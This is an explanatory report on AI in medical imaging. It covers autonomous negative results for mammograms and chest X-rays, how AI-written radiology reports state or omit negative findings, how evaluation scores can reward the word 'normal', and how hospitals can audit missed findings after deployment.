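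The team also considered whether radiologists with fewer mammograms to read, and a higher proportion of cancers among them, might find some cancers they would otherwise have missed. At the threshold of 0.05, the remaining mammograms included 129 such cancers, so radiologists would have to find 23% of them to make up for the 30 lost. Bernstein and colleagues used 30% as an illustration, which gave no overall increase in missed cancers with 36% fewer mammograms to read. They stress that the true figure is unknown. At 0.20, only 66 such cancers remained, so even finding all of them would not make up for the 141 lost.

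The threshold of 0.20 came from Youden's J, a standard method that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. The paper calls this threshold mathematically optimal, but the method values a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity equally. With these numbers, detecting one more cancer counts the same as correctly classifying 131 more healthy women's mammograms as negative, a trade-off few programmes would knowingly choose.

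In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023), Fan, Thompson and colleagues, most of them FDA staff, prefer to put explicit values on the outcomes. Such values are hard to define and justify, as Bernstein and colleagues object, but any programme that chooses a threshold is implicitly valuing the outcomes, even if it never writes the values down. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 would lose 111 more cancers that radiologists had found, in return for 3,359 fewer needless recalls and 44,093 fewer mammograms to read.

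Software designed to clear mammograms can do much better. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, applied an earlier version of the German product Vara to just over a million Norwegian examinations. If nobody had read the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores, the programme would have missed 107 of the 5,977 screen-detected cancers (1.8%), a net rate of about 1 in 6,700 unread examinations. The same group contained 625 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative result. Including them gives a gross rate of about 1 in 970.

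Not all of the 107 were subtle. In 12, both radiologists had independently rated the mammogram at least moderately suspicious. But 1,187 interval cancers were in the 30% of mammograms that radiologists would still read, and finding 9% of them would make up for the loss.

### The Spanish trial

Those two studies were retrospective. The main prospective evidence comes from the AITIC trial in Córdoba, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the method. Software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. The AI strategy labelled examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Two radiologists also read every woman's images without AI, which is the standard process.

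| 31,301 women | Two radiologists, no AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Cancers detected | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found significantly more cancers with 63.6% less reading. Its recall rate was 14.8% higher in relative terms, well above the 5% margin the team set in advance for calling the strategies equivalent. The percentages work out to about 220 extra recalls for 30 extra cancers found.

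The higher detection rate does not show that leaving examinations unread was safe. The strategy gave radiologists AI support and left some examinations unread, and the extra cancers came from the examinations they did read. Leaving 19,917 examinations unread saved 39,834 readings, but the standard process found 11 cancers in those examinations. If radiologists had used AI support and still read every examination, they could have found up to 239 cancers instead of 228.

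*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares these 11 cancers with 54 missed without AI. The comparison is uneven because the 54 are all the cancers that only the AI strategy found, while the 11 are only some of the 24 that only the standard process found. The other 13 were in examinations that radiologists read with AI support. The company also reports that, for 91% of the 11, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer, which suggests that most were hard to see.

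Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis (three-dimensional images). Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the share of reading saved for each type of image. From those shares, the net miss rate is about 1 in 1,000 for tomosynthesis and 1 in 5,400 for ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, but a programme that uses both should set and check a threshold for each.

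The trial has no usable data on interval cancers, because each woman received the benefit of both strategies and a cancer that appeared later would count against both. For the same reason, the women were never exposed to the full risk of a negative result that no clinician reads.

In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). But every examination was read by at least one radiologist. Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

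### Where autonomous negatives are allowed

European rules are the most permissive for X-rays. In 2022, ChestLink received a CE mark, the certificate a medical device needs to be sold in the European Union. MedImaging International's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* (2022) describes this as the first CE mark for a fully autonomous imaging product. The mark also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey.

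In September 2026, Vara announced a CE certificate for software that reports some mammograms as normal without a radiologist. In TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026), the company's chief executive says the software is the first breast-screening AI with this permission. Transpara's certificate does not cover the autonomous use that the Spanish trial tested.

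A certificate lets a company sell a product for a stated purpose, but national law and each screening programme's own rules can still require a human reader. Britain's medical radiation regulations require a human operator to sign off every report. Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is therefore illegal there, despite ChestLink's CE mark. The rule covers X-rays, CT and mammograms, but not retinal photographs, which involve no ionising radiation.

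The FDA allows AI to issue negative results without clinician review for diabetic retinopathy, but not under its triage category for X-rays and scans. ScreenPoint states that the agency has not cleared Transpara for autonomous use. A San Francisco hospital uses Mirai to give high-risk women faster tests, but radiologists still read the mammograms, according to HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup*.

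### Telling patients and referring doctors

In the first Danish study, the report that the AI could have issued on its own was "normal chest radiograph". A family doctor who received only those words could reasonably assume that a radiologist had looked at the image.

Nash and colleagues propose that hospitals label such reports as AI-generated, explain the software's limits to patients and tell them who is responsible for the diagnosis. Under their proposal, patients could opt out, and clinicians could ask for a radiologist's reading. British law may require an opt-out, because data protection law gives people rights over significant decisions made solely by automated means. British hospitals cannot yet offer such a service. Patients may well use the opt-out, since Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

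A report to a family doctor could read as follows.

> **Software found no abnormality on this chest X-ray. No radiologist has viewed the image.** The software looked for 75 findings [link to list]. It did not use earlier X-rays, the patient's symptoms or the reason for the request. In a Danish study, critical findings were missed in 1 in 130 X-rays with this result; the rate at this hospital is not yet known. If the patient has symptoms that could mean cancer, refer as usual despite this result. To request a radiologist's reading, call [number].

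The first line matters most because the doctor is now the only clinician who can connect the result with the patient's symptoms, and needs to know that nobody else has done so.

### The case for and against

Supporters of autonomous negatives point out that the service they would replace also has errors and delays. Even allowing for unreported trivial findings, the original Danish reports missed 39 of 597 critical X-rays. A patient with cancer is no better protected while an X-ray waits to be read than after a false negative. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in Britain have waited more than 30 days for a report, and a 30% shortage of radiologists that may reach 40% by 2028.

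Having radiologists read fewer mammograms can also reduce false alarms. Radiology Business describes a simulation with 11,592 American mammograms in which AI removed the need for radiologists to read 42% of the examinations. This reduced recalls by 31% and needle biopsies with benign results by 7%.

Schalekamp and colleagues acknowledge that the time saved on chest X-rays may be smaller than the percentages suggest, because normal X-rays are the quickest to read. The remaining X-rays would also be harder to read. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see mostly abnormal images will tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees will never acquire it. Hospitals could mix some normal images back in, but they would lose part of the time saved.

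Responsibility is unsettled too. Instructions for imaging software usually hold the clinician using it responsible for the decision, which makes little sense if no clinician was involved. Some would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital. The patient should not have to wait for a court to decide, so a hospital needs to settle liability in the purchase contract.

Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports a debate between two radiologists at a conference in December 2025. Saurabh Jha argued that a chest X-ray is a data point, like a white blood cell count, which nobody rechecks by hand. The comparison works only for a result with a narrow, known meaning. A white cell count covers only white cells, but "normal chest X-ray" implies that somebody searched the whole image. Jha's proposal for portable X-rays avoids this problem by reporting only the position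 of tubes and lines, how well the lungs are filled with air, and whether a lung has collapsed.

His opponent, Warren Gefter, thought AI was not accurate or comprehensive enough for fully autonomous reading, and that there were no reliable methods for detecting a decline in its performance. But he accepted that AI does well at identifying normal chest X-rays, and at tuberculosis screening in places with few radiologists. Both men would therefore allow autonomous results for a limited task, so they disagreed less than the title of the debate suggests.

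The case for an autonomous negative is strongest where the alternative is no reading at all. It is weaker at a hospital with a backlog. That hospital could use the same software to set the reading order, with radiologists reading flagged X-rays first and cleared ones last. Patients with suspicious findings would still get most of the benefit of faster reading. The late readings would show how many important findings the software had missed, so the hospital would know its own net miss rate, separated by severity, before deciding whether to leave any X-rays unread.

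## AI-written reports that say "normal" or say nothing

A normal report from ChestLink is based on a known list of 75 abnormalities. Newer models write the whole report, including the sentences about what is absent, and may have no such list. They generate text word by word, following patterns in the radiologists' reports used to train them. A model can therefore write "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) because of something in the image, or because radiologists often write that phrase.

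Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned* that negatives make up 71% of the statements in one large set of chest CT reports. Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* that models that write reports learn what to report and how to word it in a single step, so it is hard to tell which caused an error. With software that checks a fixed list, a developer can look up the score for effusion, and a coded negative belongs to an analysis that ran. A sentence in a generated report may have no such score or analysis behind it.

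The same habit can produce statements with no possible basis. According to *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025), models trained on reports that contain "unchanged" or "stable" learn to write these words even when there is no earlier scan to compare. A doctor can catch that mistake by checking whether an earlier scan exists, but an unfounded "no pleural effusion" is harder to catch because it looks like any other negative finding.

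### Supported, unsupported and unmentioned

Suppose a man with a cough has a chest X-ray, and the image cuts off the bottom of both lungs, where fluid collects first. The model writes: "Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax. No pleural effusion."

| | On this X-ray | What the doctor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Supported negative | "No pneumothorax" (collapsed lung). The edges of the lungs are visible, and in tests the model drops this sentence when the X-ray shows a collapse. | A collapsed lung is less likely. |
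| Unsupported negative | "No pleural effusion." The model writes this whether or not the bottom of the lungs is in the picture. | Nothing |
| Unmentioned finding | Rib fracture. The report has no sentence about the ribs. | Nothing, unless the developer has stated what an omission means |

An unsupported negative may still be true, since most patients with a cough have no effusion. But the doctor can't tell which negatives depend on the image, because they are all worded the same way. A developer can test this by giving the model many pairs of similar X-rays, one with an effusion and one without, and counting how often its statement about effusion changes.

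Even a supported negative applies only to the abnormality it names. Under the scoring rules in *RadMatch* (2026), "no consolidation" (no area of lung filled with fluid or pus) does not deny a nodule, and "no bowel obstruction" does not deny an inflamed bowel. Calling an organ "normal" denies every abnormality in it, so "the lungs are normal" is a much bigger claim than a few specific negatives.

### What the training reports leave out

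Radiologists do not report everything they could see on an X-ray. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) compared existing reports with radiologists' later annotations of the same X-rays. The reports omitted 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (43.8%), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis, or partial lung collapse (38.2%), and 16 of 142 effusions (11.3%). Often the original radiologist had a good reason. If an intensive care doctor asks whether a tube is in the right place, a mildly enlarged heart may not be worth mentioning. A model trained on these reports learns to omit the finding too, without learning the reason.

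Kobayashi and colleagues treat a finding that a report doesn't mention as unknown instead of negative. They estimate how common each finding really is and use that estimate to correct the training for cases that the reports left out. They report consistent gains in detection. The correction assumes that radiologists omit a given type of finding at random, which is doubtful if they mostly omit subtle ones. The team splits each disease by severity and location, which should reduce that problem.

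By contrast, *SemEnrich* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) adds sentences describing normal findings that the radiologist never wrote. It chooses ones that often appear alongside the report's existing sentences, without anyone checking the image. Models trained on the expanded reports scored better against unaltered test reports, with gains of 5.3% and 7.5% on two measures of clinical content.

Gulluk and Gevaert found that about 99.8% of the added sentences describe normal anatomy, but this does not show that the patient's anatomy was normal. "Normal heart size" is one of the sentences the method adds most often. In Kobayashi and colleagues' data, 14 of the 195 X-rays whose reports did not list an enlarged heart did show one. If the same rate applied here, about 7% of the added "normal heart size" sentences would be false, and the model would learn to write them.

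### How blanks changed the result of an experiment

A second AI can check a generated report, but it needs a rule for unmentioned findings. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that rule matters. One model fills in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray and can leave any of them blank. A checker, which never sees the image, then decides whether the checklist supports a single sentence, such as "no pleural effusion".

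The team tested each sentence on a pair of X-rays whose labels agreed on 11 findings and differed on the one in the sentence. With a good checklist, the checker should accept the sentence for one X-ray and reject it for the other. The score is the percentage of pairs with both verdicts right minus the percentage with both wrong, so a checklist that ignores the image scores zero.

During training, the checklist model received a reward whenever the checker reached the right verdict. Before the checker read a checklist, a program put the findings in a fixed order and entered every blank as "absent". The team then used 237 pairs from other patients to measure the gain from training, with the same saved checklists in both forms.

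| | Gain with blanks left blank | Gain with blanks entered as absent |
|---|---|---|
| Checker used in training | 3.8 points | 6.0 points |
| Independent medical checker | 7.0 points | 3.1 points |

The independent checker measured nearly twice as much improvement as the training checker when the blanks were left in, but about half as much when they were filled. Neither checker's change was statistically clear on its own, but the difference between the two changes was clear, at 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5). The entered absences accounted for most of this difference, and the fixed order accounted for little of it. A later analysis of 270 pairs from a separate group of patients found a similar difference of 7.7 points.

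The checkers handled blanks differently. When a checklist did not mention effusion and the label was negative, "no pleural effusion" was a correct sentence, but the share of such sentences accepted by each of eight checkers ranged from 1% to 97%. The training checker accepted 64%, so it often rejected correct negatives because of blanks, and filling the blanks reduced those false alarms. The independent checker already accepted 79%, so it had less room to improve. Filling the blanks also made it accept more wrong sentences of other kinds, which may be why its measured gain fell.

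Entering "absent" for findings that had been blank made the checkers agree, though it gave them no new information about the patient. Seven of the eight then accepted at least 97% of correct negatives about these findings, but also about 90% or more of incorrect ones.

The team also tried penalising blanks during training. The model then filled in all 12 findings every time, but the team detected no improvement in how well it told the X-rays apart. A hospital that makes every field compulsory could likewise get complete reports with no better information in them. The labels in this study came from the original reports, so all of these figures measure agreement with what radiologists wrote.

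### Scores that reward the word "normal"

Developers usually compare a generated report with a radiologist's report of the same scan. One common score, GREEN, uses a language model to count matching findings and errors. Li and colleagues analysed 7,820 generated CT reports and found that reports that denied a finding that was present scored 1.0 point higher out of 100 on GREEN than reports that left it out. A denial is more dangerous to the patient than an omission because it gives the doctor a reason to stop looking. A developer who picks the model with the best GREEN score could be picking the one that more often denies findings that are present.

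Seibold and colleagues' results show how much a score can depend on sentences describing normal regions. Their system detects findings, then fills in a template. When they added default sentences describing regions without a finding as normal, GREEN rose from 0.144 to 0.274, while a score for detecting 14 types of finding barely changed (0.598 to 0.596). On a second set of X-rays, they submitted the most common report in the training data for every patient, without looking at any image. No model given one frontal X-ray per patient scored higher on GREEN than this repeated report.

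The radiologist's writing habits matter as well. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite reference reports in different styles, such as an exhaustive style that lists every normal finding and a minimal one that concentrates on the important abnormalities. Radiologists compared 480 original and rewritten reports across 12 kinds of change and found a clinically important difference in only six.

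In one case, a model missed a granuloma (a small, usually harmless scar) but correctly described the lining of the lungs as normal. The same generated report scored 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against a minimal version, which summarised the normal findings in a more general phrase.

The style of the reference reports can also change which model ranks first. In a ranking of nine models by RadCliQ, another common score, Libra came first and CheXOne third. Against minimal references, CheXOne came first and Libra second. Jeong and colleagues recommend testing a model against references in several styles, and against local reports if a hospital plans to use it.

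CRIMSON was the most stable score tested, partly because it ignores normal findings. That makes comparisons fairer, but a buyer who wants to know whether to trust a model's negative findings needs a separate count of how many are wrong.

### Models that confuse "pneumonia" with "no pneumonia"

A developer might hope to check the negative statements in AI-written reports with a model that matches images to sentences. Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, tested seven such medical models with multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Each question had two versions, one with a negative such as "no pneumonia is seen" and one with a positive phrase meant to be equivalent, such as "aerated alveoli are seen" (air-filled lung tissue). All seven models did worse on the negative version.

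The phrases are not always equivalent, since a patient with pneumonia in one lung still has plenty of aerated tissue. Other pairs, such as "no cardiomegaly" and "normal heart size", are much closer in meaning.

Extra training on negated sentences helped, cutting a general-purpose model's accuracy drop on the negative versions from 15.4 percentage points to 2.8. Abbasi and colleagues did not test models that write reports, so their results do not show how often such models make this error. The results suggest that a developer should test an automatic checker on negative statements before relying on it to catch false ones.

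### Acceptable reports and hallucinations

The conference session where Jha and Gefter debated autonomous X-ray reading did not settle how good generated reports are. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* gives figures from Eun Kyoung Hong, a thoracic radiologist at Stanford, who compared four models. The share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%, and the share with hallucinations from 5% to 55%. RSNA names no publication for this comparison and does not define "acceptable", so it is hard to conclude more from these ranges than that the choice of model matters a great deal.

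A separate, fully described study found different ranges. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists rate reports from five models on 478 emergency patients, without knowing the source of each report. Depending on the model, they judged 41.1% to 84.5% of the AI reports acceptable with at most minor changes, compared with 74.3% of the original radiologists' reports. Hallucinations appeared in 0.3% to 17.4% of the AI reports. AIRead did best on both measures, and its maker, Soombit.ai, is one of the study's listed affiliations.

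A model that rarely hallucinates may still produce many false negatives. Hong's and Lim's studies both define a hallucination as information that the model could not have got from its input, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. Writing "no pneumothorax" when the lung has collapsed is not a hallucination by this definition, because an X-ray can show a pneumothorax. In Lim and colleagues' study, MAIRA-2 had the most hallucinations, but Lingshu had the highest rate of unacceptable, clinically significant errors (43.0% of ratings, against 24.5% for MAIRA-2). In one case, Lingshu failed to report a large collapsed lung in a 26-year-old with chest pain.

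The radiologists' reports were also much shorter, with a median of five words compared with MedGemma's 275. Doctors at that hospital may have learned that a five-word report means the radiologist saw nothing else worth mentioning, but they have no such experience with a new model's reports of any length.

### Leaving out a doubtful negative

Li and colleagues built a system that decides whether each negative is worth the risk. For every possible finding, it estimates the probability that a radiologist's report would call it present, call it absent or not mention it. If the finding is too unlikely to report as present, the system writes a negative only when

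P(absent) > 4 × P(present) + 0.3 × P(unmentioned).

Suppose the estimates for an effusion are 60% absent, 10% present and 30% unmentioned. The right-hand side is 49%, so the system writes "no pleural effusion". If the estimates are instead 55%, 15% and 30%, the right-hand side is 69%, and the system doesn't mention effusion.

| | False denials per 100 reports |
|---|---|
| Three earlier systems | 33 to 64 |
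| Similar model without the planning step | 30.0 |
| New system, allowed to leave findings out | 20.5 |
| New system, with a negative for nearly every finding not reported | 52.8 |

The last version's reports were about 4.5 times as long and averaged 53 negatives each. Only about one in 100 of those negatives contradicted the reference, but that still amounted to about one false denial for every two reports.

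A system can also make few false denials because it writes very little. When Li and colleagues removed the information about which finding each sentence should cover, false denials fell to 12.9 per 100 reports, but the system missed 1.4 more findings per report.

The rule turns some false denials into omissions, which is safer, but the doctor can't tell why the finished report doesn't mention a finding. The system may have been uncertain about it, or radiologists may rarely mention it.

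### Evidence for a negative, and "not assessed"

Seibold and colleagues' system links each reported abnormality to a region of the image, so a doctor can check it. On one test set, the region contained the centre of the radiologist's box for every finding the system named. Sentences that report something as normal are not linked to a region. With the template, "no finding" in a region means that the detector reported nothing there. This is better than a phrase used out of habit, but it does not show that the region was visible.

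*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes another approach, in which a separate AI agent writes about each region. A doctor can at least see which regions were assessed separately. An agent can still describe a region as normal by default, so its developer would need to test it on matched pairs too.

A more direct remedy is a template that allows "not assessed" as an answer. The closest tested equivalent is Li and colleagues' option to leave a finding out. There seems to be no published trial of an explicit "not assessed" field in AI-written reports. For the man with a cough, the template could look like this.

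> **Heart size:** normal
>
> **Pneumothorax:** not detected
>
> **Pleural effusion:** not assessed (bottom of both lungs outside the image)
>
> **Rib fracture:** not assessed (software does not look for fractures)
>
> **Change since last X-ray:** not assessed (no earlier image supplied)

The doctor now has a reason to repeat the X-ray if an effusion would change the treatment. The language model should not decide when to write "not assessed", because it could also learn to write that phrase by default. Separate software should fill in the field using the list of findings the developer has tested, the images received, and a check that the relevant body part is in view. The language model can then turn those entries into sentences, and a final check can reject any negative finding without a matching entry.

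## Auditing negative outputs after deployment

Checking an AI-written report can confirm that each negative statement is based on an analysis, but not that the statement is true. To find out whether it is true, a hospital has to compare negative outputs with what later happened to the patients.

### Why missed cases stay hidden

Suppose the software and the radiologist both miss a small subdural bleed in the 70-year-old who fell, and the patient returns three weeks later with a much larger one. An investigator who opens the first scan will find a signed report that does not mention the bleed, and will probably record a radiologist's error. If the hospital did not store the software's negative output, the file will not show that the software missed the bleed too. And if the bleed had healed by itself, nobody would have opened the scan again.

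False alarms are easier to notice than missed bleeds because a radiologist sees each one. Radiologists would soon complain if an update doubled the false alarms, but doubling the missed bleeds would only slightly reduce the number of alerts, which could even feel like an improvement. RSNA (2026) warned FDA in February that failures in radiology AI "may be silent" and appear as missed findings or delayed diagnoses.

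RSNA was responding to a petition that Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, filed in October 2025 to exempt some imaging software from 510(k) review. Only manufacturers with an earlier clearance would have qualified, and they would have had to monitor the exempt products after sale. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily detect any change that affected safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing.

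FDA refused on 1 April 2026 and rejected that argument. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that it may not be clear whether the radiologist, the software and the patient's true condition agree until after a misdiagnosis. Its example was a positive screening mammogram, which a doctor often cannot confirm or dismiss without a biopsy. Negatives are even harder to check, because a woman with a negative mammogram does not normally have a biopsy, and a missed cancer may take years to cause symptoms.

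The agency also disclosed that, over several years, it had put every application under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai treats this as a sign that FDA should re-examine its evidence requirements. Either side could cite the figure, but it covers only applications, so it does not show how often products lose accuracy once hospitals use them.

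Refusing the petition kept the review before sale but did little for audits afterwards. The petition's conditions included letting users export the AI results, which would have made auditing easier. The American College of Radiology (2026) points out that US radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for monitoring AI, and that small practices may lack the resources to verify a product's performance themselves. An audit therefore has to be cheap enough for a hospital to repeat.

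### An audit in five steps

A hospital could audit three months or a year of scans at a time.

1. **Confirm that the analysis ran on every eligible case.** The auditor should start from the scanner's list, because the software's own log omits scans it never received. Each scan then counts as completed, abstained, failed, out of scope or never sent. If 2,000 eligible scans produced 1,900 results, the hospital has 100 gaps to explain before it calculates any error rate.

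2. **Compare the AI negatives with the final reports.** This needs little equipment. For *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, researchers put the AI outputs and radiologists' reports for 650 consecutive scans into spreadsheets, and two of them, one a high-school student, extracted the findings from the reports. But the radiologists had access to the AI's results when they wrote those reports, so the reports were not an independent check.

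3. **Follow the patients.** Later scans, operations and readmissions can reveal a missed bleed within weeks, while a missed cancer may require a year or more and a link to a cancer registry. Somebody then has to look at the first scan again, because the later bleed could be new. Corrections to signed reports are another source. Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, searched a database of 13 million radiology reports and found 3,469 chest X-ray reports with a later addition. After they excluded typing errors and similar cases, 279 patients remained whose reports had missed a finding or named the wrong side. Such a search is quick but finds only errors that somebody noticed.

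4. **Review a random sample of cases that both the AI and the radiologist called negative.** The reviewer should read each scan before seeing either result. The British teleradiology audit *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* used this order, and none of its 30 auditors reviewed their own reports. However, they chose cases from a shared list, partly according to which clients' records they could open. A computer should draw the sample instead. Adding some scans with known bleeds would keep reviewers alert and show how often they miss one themselves.

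5. **Split the results by type of finding, scanner, software version and patient group.** A good average can conceal a scanner on which the software misses far more.

### How many shared negatives to review

Step 4 takes the most time, so its sample size should be calculated. If a share *p* of the shared negatives contain a missed bleed, the chance that *n* random cases include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

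A reviewer who finds no misses in 100 cases can therefore rule out only rates above 3%. To support a rate below 0.25%, the hospital needs 3 ÷ 0.0025, or 1,200 cases without a miss. At three minutes per scan, that is 60 hours of a radiologist's time. (This limit is one-sided, which suits a hospital that only wants to know how bad the rate could be. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided interval would be about 3.7/*n*.)

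Each miss the reviewers find increases the number of cases needed.

| Misses found | Upper 95% limit | Cases needed to support a rate below 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1,200 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1,900 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2,520 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 3,100 |

A sample of 1,200 is also likely to fail a system that meets the target. If the true rate were 0.1%, well within the target, the sample would contain at least one miss about seven times out of ten, and the hospital could not support its claim. With 3,100 cases and up to three misses allowed, the chance of passing rises from 30% to about 62%. The hospital must fix the sample size in advance, because the 95% limit no longer holds if an auditor keeps adding cases until the result looks good.

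The same arithmetic applies within each group in step 5. If 150 of the 1,200 scans came from an older scanner and none contained a miss, the upper limit for that scanner would be 2%, eight times the overall limit.

### What an audit of disagreements leaves out

Many hospitals will be tempted to skip step 4 and check only the cases in which the AI and the report disagree, as the British chest X-ray trial did. This underestimates how many findings the AI misses, and the underestimate grows if radiologists come to rely on the software.

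Suppose the software returns 10,000 negatives a year and 45 of them miss a bleed. In the first year, radiologists find 36 of the 45. By the third year, they search less carefully after a negative, which Karraz and Shahin call AI omission trust, and they find only 20.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the software missed | 45 | 45 |
| Found by radiologists, so visible as disagreements | 36 | 20 |
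| Missed by both | 9 | 25 |
| Error rate from disagreements alone | 0.36% | 0.20% |
| True false omission rate | 0.45% | 0.45% |

The audit would show that the software's error rate had fallen by almost half, while the number of patients sent home with an unreported bleed had nearly tripled.

A random sample of the shared negatives would correct this. In year 3, the 9,980 shared negatives contain 25 bleeds, so a sample of 1,200 would include three on average. Scaling up gives 3 ÷ 1,200 × 9,980, or about 25 shared misses. Adding the 20 misses already found through disagreements gives an estimate of 45 wrong negatives out of 10,000, or 0.45%. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.25% to 0.93%, but even its lower end is above the 0.20% estimated from disagreements alone.

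### A second reading of 25,104 chest X-rays

*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a large disagreement check at two Dutch hospitals. After radiologists had signed their reports, software from Oxipit, the maker of ChestLink, compared its analysis of each X-ray with the report. The software found a possible omission in 5,289 cases (21.1%). A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed all of these and sent 47 back to the hospitals. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant.

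The 35 were 25 lung nodules or masses, six small collapsed lungs and four consolidations. One nodule was in a 63-year-old woman with ovarian cancer, whose X-ray the original radiologist had reported as normal. A CT scan confirmed that the cancer had spread to her lung. Of the 12 cases the hospitals rejected, seven showed no definite abnormality, three showed something already known and unchanged, and two were not clinically relevant.

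The review took less than five hours, or about three seconds per case, and confirmed one omission for every 151 disagreements. But a radiologist working at that speed without the patients' earlier scans could easily have dismissed some real omissions, and nobody rechecked the 5,242 rejected cases. Vague reports also caused unnecessary work. In a sample of 529 disagreements, 94 reports contained phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the software could not match to a specific finding.

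This check measured omissions by the radiologists. To measure omissions by the AI, a hospital would list the cases in which the radiologist's report mentions a finding that the software did not flag. The hospitals' software excluded images taken from front to back, the usual method at the bedside, so the results do not cover many of the sickest patients.

At the general hospital, 0.1% of X-rays had confirmed omissions, compared with 0.3% at the cancer centre. The study cites two earlier studies that looked only at X-rays reported as normal, where 2.4% and 11.3% had important missed findings. These differences probably depend on how the researchers selected X-rays and what they counted as important, as well as on the radiologists. A hospital will therefore learn more by repeating its own audit with the same rules than by comparing its rate with a published one.

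### Pooling results in a registry

Few hospitals see enough chronic subdural bleeds, or enough patients on one scanner, to complete step 5 alone. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry combines AI results from many sites with radiologists' reports and technical details of the scans. *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) lists the data that sites send.

| Type of data | Fields |
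|---|---|
| Required with each AI result | Patient and examination numbers, date of scan, what the output refers to, the result, manufacturer, model, software version, hosting platform, date of analysis |
| Optional | Age, sex, race, ethnicity, examination name, type of scan, body part, use of contrast |
| Details of the scan | Equipment manufacturer, magnet strength, number of CT detectors and similar settings |

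The software version and date of analysis are especially useful because they let an auditor see whether misses increased after an update. RSNA asked FDA to require manufacturers to document every change, and called for long-term access to old versions. A hospital could then run a missed case through the old and new versions to see whether the update caused the miss. The registry replaces patient and examination numbers with codes that only the submitting hospital can trace, so the hospital can still find the patients behind a suspicious pattern.

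The required fields cover only analyses that produced a result, so each hospital still has to count those that failed or never started. A hospital that omits the optional fields for age, sex and race cannot use the registry to compare those groups. If the AI and the report both miss a bleed, comparing them will show agreement, no matter how many hospitals take part.

The College suggested that, if FDA granted the exemption, it should require manufacturers and hospitals to take part in such a registry, with results separated by patient and technical subgroup. FDA refused the exemption, so the proposal had no effect.

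### Recording a finding that the AI missed

When a radiologist finds a bleed after a negative output, the hospital needs a record that an auditor can count. IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), a profile still in trial implementation, provides codes for such records. A reviewer can mark each AI result as accepted, modified, rejected or impossible to assess, and mark a finding the AI missed as "added". Another code marks results that nobody has assessed.

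The record also shows whether the judgment was based on an automated comparison with one radiologist's report, a review by one person, or a review by several. An auditor can use this to separate strong evidence from weak. When a reviewer corrects a result, such as a wrong negative, the archive hides the original from routine view but keeps it available to authorised users.

"Added" works less well with some products. If the AI returned its result as a picture or PDF, reviewers can assess it only as a whole and cannot add a finding to it, so the reviewing software has to create a separate result for the missed bleed.

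An audit can also miscount errors. Suppose the AI stored "haemorrhage not suspected" and the radiologist finds a bleed. The radiologist might reject the stored negative, add the bleed, or do both. IHE's suggested formulas count rejected results as false positives and added ones as false negatives, so doing both would count one miss as both a false positive and a false negative. IHE notes that the meaning of "positive" and "negative" can vary with the measure. A hospital could avoid the problem by counting one false negative for each scan with an added finding and ignoring the rejected negative.

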